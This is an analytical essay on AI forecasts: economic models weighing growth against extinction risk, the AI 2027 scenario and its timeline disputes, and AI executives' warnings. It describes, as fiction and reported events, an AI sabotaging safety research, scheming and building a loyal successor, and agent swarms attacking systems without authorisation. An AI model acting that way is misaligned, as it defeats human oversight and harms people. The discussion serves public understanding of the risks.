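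The best defence of drawing the extremes is that serious forecasts do differ this much. Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A chart with only the trend and the modest boost would have suggested that experts disagree by a few thousand dollars. Leaving off extinction would also have implied that its probability is zero, which is a stronger claim than that there is "little empirical evidence" for it.

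Economists can also model a steep upward line. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI did almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP would grow 15% a year, doubling the economy every five years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline of 4% to 5% is for total GDP rather than GDP per person, but it is still far above the modest line, so the part of the chart that looked most sober in 2025 may have held up worst.

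Drawing the extremes seems right on balance, but Wynne and Derr should have put their doubts about them on the chart itself, so that nobody could share the extremes without the doubts.

### What probabilities would have added

Governments have also published AI scenarios without probabilities, so readers of those scenarios and of the Dallas Fed chart have to supply their own. "Not much weight" could mean one chance in 10,000 or one in 50. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) values preventing one death at $10 million, a typical US figure. At that rate, a 0.01% risk of extinction is as bad as losing about $1,000 per person, and a 2% risk is as bad as losing $200,000. Moneywise calculates that the modest boost would be worth about $2,900 per person a year by 2050. With a 0.01% risk, policymakers could reasonably concentrate on productivity. With a 2% risk, the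 extinction line would matter far more than the modest one, even though 2% is also "not much".

Probabilities alone would not be enough to compare policies, though. If income on the benign line really goes to infinity, any chance of that, however small, makes average income infinite, even if extinction has a 99% probability. To get a sensible answer, economists average utility (the well-being people get from what they consume) instead of income.

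### How much extinction risk abundance is worth

Jones imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while the AI runs, and the AI kills everyone with probability δ per year. Consumption per person therefore reaches *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), where *c*₀ is today's level, and the chance of surviving is e^(−δ*T*). If being dead counts as zero, the society should choose *T* to maximise

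e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*)

where *u* is utility. Running the AI a little longer lowers the first factor at the rate δ and raises the second at the rate *g*/*v*, where *v* = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) and *u*′(*c*) is the utility of an extra dollar. The society should therefore continue as long as *v* is below *g*/δ. In plain terms, *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, since each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

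How fast it rises depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* if γ = 1

The constant *ū* makes life better than death, and Jones sets it so that *v* is 6 today. The number γ controls how quickly extra money loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

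Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/δ is 10, and the society should stop when *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

| γ | Consumption when the society stops | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, *v* is 6 + log *c* (counting today's consumption as 1), so it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, about 55, which takes 40 years of AI. With γ = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below today's *v* of 6, so the society should never switch the AI on, whichever γ is right. Jones says that both risk figures, which lead to such different advice, are made up.

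Income matters too. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5, and would gain from the AI even at a 2% yearly risk.

Jones's second model is closer to the Dallas Fed chart. It represents AI as a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or growth jumps from 2% to 10% a year. In a more extreme version, if people survive, consumption becomes infinite immediately instead. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

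| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little to utility when γ is 2 or 3, because utility then has a ceiling, *ū*. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7 and the average American is already at 6, so even a perfect singularity would raise utility by only a sixth. If the choice were between 6 forever and a gamble on 7, an extinction risk of up to 1/7, or 14%, would be acceptable. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to 7 over time, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

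Longer lives affect the acceptable risk differently from higher incomes because they and extinction are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the acceptable risk with γ = 2 and 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes is about equal to the limit if AI only makes people richer, and far below it if AI also doubles their lifespan. A forecast of "abundance" that doesn't say whether it includes medical advances therefore leaves out something that matters more here than the amount of money.

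Jones doesn't offer these as recommendations, and some of the assumptions are debatable. The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people consider extinction worse, and giving it more weight would lower the limits. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

### One p(doom), several forecasts

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, breaks p(doom) into four probabilities:

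- *p*₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people
- *p*₂, the chance that it then takes over the important decisions
- *p*₃, the chance that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start
- *p*₄, the chance that its goals are good at first but that it can't be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong

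Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from goals that go wrong later, so

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Growiec and Prettner illustrate this with invented values. Three sets of these values give a p(doom) between 15% and 20%. Multiplying out the other branches gives the full outcome distributions.

| | Unsure about everything | AI certain, takeover unlikely | AI certain, takeover likely but probably friendly |
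|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% |
| No transformative AI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformative AI, people stay in charge | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| AI takes over and life is wonderful | 6% | 10.5% | 65% |
| Doom | 19% | 19.5% | 15% |

Only the last column puts most of its probability on utopia. In the other two, the most likely future is fairly ordinary. A guarantee that people stay in charge would eliminate the probability of doom in every column, but it would also lower the probability of utopia by 6 points in the first column and 65 in the last. These losses depend on the paper's assumption that growth can explode only if AI makes the decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. Someone who thinks people could stay in charge and still get most of the benefits would expect a much smaller loss.

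The paper's welfare figures allow a rough comparison if ordinary growth is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a future without a takeover counts as ordinary growth. With γ = 1, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after a friendly takeover, utopia is worth about 183. The expected values of the three columns are then 86, 89 and 139, so AI looks like a good bet under the last forecast and a bad one under the other two, even though the p(doom) figures are only about four points apart.

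With γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, utopia is worth only 100.3, and the three columns are worth 81, 81 and 85. All three are bad bets, and their values depend almost entirely on p(doom). On these assumptions, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%.

That limit is much lower than Jones's, partly because the paper counts life as worth nothing at a subsistence level of consumption, and its published results fit a starting level about 47,000 times higher. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with the 6 that Jones takes from US data. Jones notes that Americans live about 50 times better than people in the poorest countries. If today's consumption is set at 50 times subsistence instead, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 9%. The three columns then come to about 82, 82 and 91, so AI is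 still a bad bet in each.

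## AI 2027, a story with two endings and forecasts in the appendix

The Dallas Fed article described extreme futures without giving them probabilities. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, combines a story with numerical forecasts. The story describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive, then offers two endings, in one of which nearly everyone is killed. Separate supplements give estimates of how long each step might take. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Many readers took the year in the title as the forecast, although none of the authors had a median as early as 2027.

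### One storyline and a fork

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough to speed up AI research. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model, and the race between the two countries intensifies. Each generation of AI then builds the next one faster. The version with the race ending has four milestones:

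| Milestone | Meaning | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding work of the best AI engineers, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the thinking involved in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best person | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

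AI 2027 forecasts the time between two milestones by first estimating how long people alone would need to get from one to the other, and then how much AI would speed them up.

In September 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to it, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been sabotaging the work. Tools that read its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments. None of this is proof, and the Chinese project is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials must decide what to do, and the reader chooses which decision it makes.

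If the committee presses on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. AIs come to run the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build a weaker system that reasons in English, so that people can read its plans. This ending falls short of utopia because, although most people end up much better off than they expected in 2025, a small group holds enormous power. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the group's rule could fairly be called "technofeudalism".

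### How likely the authors thought it was

*AI 2027* doesn't give a probability for either ending. The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It then returned to the point where the endings split and asked what would most likely leave people in control. So the race ending is a guess at what will happen, while the slowdown ending is closer to a forecast of what success would look like if it came. But the website presents the two side by side under "Choose Your Ending", and a reader could easily assume they are equally likely.

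In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the authors, gave several reasons for the second ending. One was that a single ending might have made the team look more confident than it was. The two endings show that the authors were unsure whether things would go well, but both follow the same story up to the autumn of 2027, so a reader could wrongly think they were sure about the timing.

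Max Harms criticizes the slowdown ending as too optimistic. His essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), calls the race ending the only realistic path and the slowdown ending "an exercise in hope". Harms doesn't object to such exercises but wants authors to label them. Lifland partly agrees. The AI 2027 team tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics believable. The published slowdown ending works only because a pause of a few months turns out to be enough.

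For the details of the story, the authors recorded many doubts in footnotes and expandable boxes:

- Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AI develops a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.
- They consider it "very plausible" that researchers would fail to catch Agent-4 scheming, in which case the fork would never happen.
- If the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".
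- Progress during 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster.

The story is also too smooth. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. In any one month, most likely nothing does, so an author who always picks the most likely next step will write a story with no shocks. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one shock is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%, even though any particular story with a shock is less likely than the smooth one. Harms argues that surprises such as wars, tariffs and sudden regulation can slow AI down more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up. If so, a story without surprises will usually be too fast.

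### Why the title says 2027

When the team began the first draft in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, but by February 2025 it had moved to 2028. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and because, as Alexander admitted, changing it would have been annoying. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%. Lifland's median was 2031, and the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there is about a 20% chance that things go at least that quickly.

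The year with the highest probability can come well before the median if the distribution is skewed, meaning that it has a long tail on one side. AI can arrive only a little earlier than expected, since it can't arrive in the past, but it can arrive decades later. Here is an invented forecast with this shape:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
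| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 9% | 64% |
| 2031 | 7% | 71% |
| 2032 | 5% | 76% |
| 2033 to 2050 | 18% (1% a year) | 94% |
| After 2050 | 6% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. If AGI arrivals after 2050 average out to 2100, the mean is about 2035. Someone with this forecast could truthfully name 2027, 2029 or 2035 as their year for AGI, and would be 72% confident that it will not arrive by the end of 2027.

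When the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project explained in the first footnote, but not in the foreword, that the scenario "depicts something like our mode" and that its medians were somewhat longer. In a box in the main text, it also described AI progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase seems to refer to the speed of improvement once it begins, but a reader could easily have taken it to refer to the date.

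### The "delayed" doomsday

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his usual answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI sceptic, were among the project's critics that month. A group that names a forecast after a year should expect people to hold it to that year. On 22 November the authors added a note to the foreword saying that they had considered 2027 the most likely year but that their median forecasts were later.

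In December they released a new forecasting model, and in January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's headline was that the expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027, which is wrong even as a summary of the story, where people die in 2030. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called the scenario speculative. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Kokotajlo, avoided presenting it as a firm prediction by describing a forecast of how the world *might* get to AGI by 2027.

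*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's reply, sorts the mistakes into three groups.

**Some outlets implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.** The correction names the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror. The format made this mistake more likely than any other, because a title with a year in it and a story with dates for every month sound confident, and one footnote can't do much to offset that. Lifland has said the name made people focus on the date more than the team anticipated.

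Some newspapers exaggerated the change in the forecast by comparing the old mode, 2027, with a new median. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared it with the new model's output when its parameters were set to their median values, and the Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. AI 2027's authors share the blame, and admit that they had not reported their new mode or their old medians very prominently.

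**Some outlets attributed one author's forecast to another.** The new model's website opened with Lifland's parameters, and the same four outlets presented the results as Kokotajlo's. They read carelessly, since the website stated next to the graphs whose parameters they were. The authors have since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default anyway.

Comparing like with like gives smaller changes:

| Forecast for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
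|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | About 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years later |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years later |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3 to 4 years later |

Someone who compared the title with Lifland's new median would think the forecast had moved eight years later, more than twice the actual shift in either author's median. The smaller shift was still a real change, and the authors were wrong to the extent that AI progress had been slower than in their scenario. But Kokotajlo's median had gone from roughly 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by that November, so a shift of two or three years is small by comparison.

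In April 2025, Harms predicted the backlash, writing that people would look back on the scenario and think it was too fast. Harms blamed this largely on readers who don't understand predictions, but also wished the authors had made the warning more visible. The second point seems more useful, since authors have more control over a foreword than over their readers.

### The model behind the date

The supplements probably made the date look better founded than it was. In 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model that forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. The model uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long the coding tasks an AI can complete would take a skilled person. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and faster after that.

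The simplest version of the model starts with AIs that can do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 45% to a steady exponential and another 45% to a faster curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings on the faster curve, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

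So the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years. The curve reaches that in about 37 months if it starts from 15 minutes, and in about 45 months if it starts from 15 billionths of a second. An AI with a time horizon sixty billion times shorter would be only eight months behind, before counting any help that AI gives to AI research.

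titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other predicted a few months. With only 11 data points, the choice of curve matters far more than the data. Another complaint was that a graph the authors had shared widely as their prediction didn't come from the model. They have since replaced it, and a note on the website acknowledges a mistake in how they generated the original.

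Lifland accepted some of these points, and corrections made by July 2025 moved the median for the superhuman coder about 1.5 years later. But in the AXRP interview Lifland still defended a faster-than-exponential curve. An AI that beats the best people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, more or less by definition, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. Lifland also thinks an AI needs many new skills to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones, but few to go from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year ones. The newer model assigns a probability of about 90% to faster-than-exponential growth, but with a wide range of rates instead of a fixed 10%.

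This seems like a decent argument that the time horizon will eventually become infinite. It helps much less in deciding whether that happens in 2027 or in 2053, and Lifland concedes that setting the shape of the curve is perhaps the method's biggest limitation. titotal also doubted the value of the whole exercise, but Lifland rejects that criticism. A model with large errors can still be worth publishing, since outsiders found these errors only because the code was public.

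The critique did less damage to the story than one might expect, because the story didn't depend much on the model. According to Lifland, by the time the team finished the timelines forecast, moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the team wrote the supplement mainly to explain its reasoning. But a reader who saw a dated story next to simulations could reasonably have assumed that the simulations had produced the dates.

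### Broad timelines

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had 2028 as the most likely year for AGI but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Advocates of "broad timelines" argue that no single year can summarize such a forecast. If an expert says "four years", most people hear "three to five years" and complain when the date passes. A better summary might be that AGI could come as early as next year or as late as six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it falls outside that range.

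Kokotajlo's forecast can also go into units that matter to a government:

| When AGI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| During the current US presidential term | 28% |
| During the next term | 35% |
| During the term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A table like this is probably the most useful format for an official. It shows that the next term is the most likely, but that a plan based on it will be wrong about two times in three.

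Few people dispute that forecasts should be broad, but people disagree about how to act on them. Some argue that people working on AI safety should still concentrate on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early, because they are more dangerous and leave less time to prepare, and because work aimed at them is usually useful later too. Others answer that long projects lose less value than people think. A book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the world first. Both sides could be right for different people, since someone who is unusually good at founding research fields shouldn't necessarily drop that work for a six-month project.

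In the same discussion, some people argued that AI 2027 should have been set in 2029 or 2030, because if 2027 passes quietly, many will dismiss everyone who warned about AI. Others replied that it is right to warn people about a serious risk even if it is less than 50% likely to come that soon. Most people won't read a probability distribution, so one suggestion was to say that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That is less catchy than "AI 2027", but it would still be fair in 2028.

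According to Lifland's figures from early 2026, Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, half of what he had given at publication. That number would have made a better headline than a delay. Lifland added that impressive new models might move both authors' medians somewhat earlier again, and the AI Futures Project later published another update with its views as of April 2026.

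### What a vivid story is good for

AI 2027 is a story because its authors thought that people who warned of an AI takeover rarely described how one would happen. Lifland argues that a concrete scenario feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument, and gives critics something specific to disagree with. People who write a scenario also have to make choices that they could otherwise avoid. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and took comments from more than 100 people. When they tried and failed to write a longer slowdown, they learned how much international cooperation a safe outcome might need.

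Experiments have shown that detail can make a story seem likelier than it is. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote in response to AI 2027. Without alternatives, readers are likely to treat one detailed story as *the* forecast. Some forecasters have tried to prevent this by attaching forecasting questions to several scenarios.

Stories may be more useful for testing policies than for predicting dates. In what supporters call "scenario scrutiny", anyone who proposes a policy writes a detailed story of a world that adopts it and looks for the point at which the policy fails. *AI 2027* has a small example, in which OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment. The company defines deployment as public release and keeps its most dangerous model for internal use, so it never has to tell the institute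 about that model. A summary of the policy would probably have left out this loophole, which negotiators of such an agreement can close by changing one definition. The exercise is useful even if the story is very unlikely to happen, because the same loophole would exist in many other futures.

A story is a limited test of a policy because the author decides how every character behaves. A policy can pass just because its supporter wrote the story. Showing that a policy is robust would require testing it in several stories written by people who disagree.

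In July 2026 the project used the same method to present its own recommendations. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China verify each other's compliance and prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the authors want a "verified slowdown" and an international deal between all the major powers. Before the plan was published, Lifland had described it as partly prescriptive, with the US government acting as the authors hope it would.

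This time the story as a whole has probabilities. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5% to 20% chance that something like the plan happens, and about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it does, so the chance of a deal that also avoids catastrophe is about 4% to 17%. These numbers make it much harder to mistake the plan for a prediction. Still, anyone who knows only the titles of the two scenarios could conclude that the authors have moved their forecast from 2027 to 2040.

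## AI company leaders who predict both abundance and disaster

Daniel Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he published a story in which AI kills nearly everyone. Dario Amodei gives similar warnings while running Anthropic, which competes to build the most advanced AI, and he also makes some of the most hopeful predictions in the field. His listeners have to judge both his motives and a forecast of both abundance and disaster. These two questions became hard to separate in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest and his posts drew more than 100 million views.

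### What Amodei, Altman and Musk have forecast

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working much faster than a person. He thinks it could make the most important kinds of discovery in biology at least ten times as frequent. The forecast assumes that "everything goes right", and Amodei writes that the risks are all that stands in the way of a fundamentally positive future. He says he rarely talks about the benefits because company leaders who do so can sound like propagandists.

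Amodei gave his 25% and 75% figures eleven months later, at an event run by Axios, after saying that he hated the term p(doom).

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, covers the dangers of AI, including AI systems that turn on people, terrorists who use AI to make weapons, and dictators or companies that use it to seize power. He rejected the idea that disaster is inevitable, or that theory alone shows it to be probable, and wrote that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He also called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down.

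By September he wanted to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, began with the benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and then argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

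1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

Other leaders have made similar forecasts. In a 2023 interview, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the best case was so good that he found it hard to imagine, and that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". According to Axios, Elon Musk has put p(doom) as high as 20%, and said in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Both men backed Amodei's September essay. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's first commitment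 and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

### The resignation and the 10%

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private.

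Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), publicly said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also called the current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, but the headline mentions only the 10%. His number also did not include the chance of a good outcome, so people who had never heard a forecast of both abundance and disaster saw only the worst part.

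The posts spread quickly, and Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes Geoffrey Hinton calling Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight, and the presenter answering "Wow. Oh my god". According to Axios, the estimate shocked people because 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, while to outsiders it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

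Politicians of both parties reacted within two days. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, quote Democratic senator Chris Murphy on a "blind race to build a death machine first". Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks frightening and said AI needed guardrails. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and later called the fears a hoax. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published his essay on slowing down on 12 September.

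Many people took Hubinger's post for a gaffe or for marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Over the next month, critics of the AI companies made at least four charges, often in the same article. Each charge needs its own answer, because a good reply to one can fail to address another.

### Do the forecasts contradict each other?

Musk's 20% chance of disaster is consistent with an outcome that is "most likely good", and Amodei's two long essays describe what could happen if people handle AI well and what could go wrong if they don't.

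The 25% is harder to reconcile with Amodei's most recent position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Someone who believes this can still put the overall risk at 25%, but only if they think people may well choose badly. The table shows how high the risk after bad choices must be for the overall risk to reach 25%, if "very small" means 5%.

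| Chance that people choose well | Risk after good choices | Risk after bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 5% | 45% |
| 70% | 5% | 72% |
| 80% | 5% | Impossible (over 100%) |

In the last row, the overall risk is only 24% even if bad choices are certain to lead to disaster. Someone who holds both beliefs must therefore think there is more than a one-in-five chance that people choose badly. Amodei gave the 25% figure before the events that changed his mind about slowing down, so his number may be different now. But a leader who says that the risk can be very small should also say how likely he thinks the good choices are, because otherwise some listeners will take his statement as reassurance and others as a warning.

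Taken literally, the 25% and 75% also fit poorly with his essays. In January he wrote that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and create personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars. A world with a cure for cancer, mass unemployment and a few people rich enough to control governments is hard to put in either category. He probably didn't intend the two numbers to describe the full range of outcomes, but journalists can quote them much more easily than a long essay.

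Amodei's views on policy did change. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, introduced the September essay to French readers by asking whether he had changed doctrine. Part of the change is an ordinary update on evidence. In January Amodei had written that there was a decent chance much stronger action would eventually be justified, if stronger evidence of concrete danger appeared, and in September he pointed to such evidence.

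But in January he also argued that stopping wasn't feasible, because nobody could convince authoritarian countries to do it. An incident with rogue agents makes slowing down more desirable but doesn't make a treaty much easier to enforce. It might help a little if it frightens other governments too, and the White House did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents that month. Still, the September essay asks for global coordination only as far as possible, which doesn't really answer the January objection.

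The change is smaller than "must slow" and "untenable" suggest. In January, Amodei had already accepted a slightly slower pace, made possible by denying advanced chips to autocracies. In September he wrote that progress would still seem fast, and in November he again called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Warnings as advertising

The simplest version of the marketing charge is that company leaders don't believe their own warnings and issue them to make AI sound powerful. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls this clearly false and gives three reasons.

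**People with nothing to sell are also worried.** Alexander cites the 2024 AI Impacts survey, in which over half of the researchers gave human extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about AI's dangers. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, and Coxon probably gave up millions. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so running an AI company does not by itself lead people to predict doom.

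**Amodei and Altman worried about AI before they ran AI companies.** In October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate about superintelligence and human survival with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he warned on a podcast about an arms race between AI developers. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

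The events of September support Alexander's view that it would be a very bad plot. Senators demanded new rules, a bill to ban superintelligence was already on its way, and AI stocks fell.

I think the second reason has the strongest evidence. It would be hard to explain Amodei's 2013 views as an attempt to raise the share price of a company founded seven years later.

 I would not lean on the stock price, since one bad week says little about what the warnings do for sales over several years.

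In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, communication professor Serazio (2026) accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings work as advertising, whether or not anyone intends them to. A customer may reason that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation can surely handle email. Alexander's evidence is about whether the warnings are sincere, so it doesn't address this claim. Testing it would require evidence on whether warnings make businesses and investors more willing to pay, and Serazio offers none.

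A listener can still give different weight to different speakers. Suppose a listener is initially 50% confident that a speaker is truly afraid of AI. A company leader might have a 90% chance of issuing warnings if afraid and a 60% chance if only trying to sell a product, so a warning should raise the listener's confidence to only 60%. A researcher might have a 5% chance of resigning and giving up a fortune if afraid and a 0.5% chance if not, so a resignation should raise it to about 91%. These invented numbers illustrate why Coxon's resignation moved people more than years of similar warnings from executives.

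People who sincerely estimate the risk can also be wrong. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI-caused extinction. This is a fair complaint about how Hubinger's figure was reported. He had presented it as his personal view, but headlines such as Maxwell's left that out.

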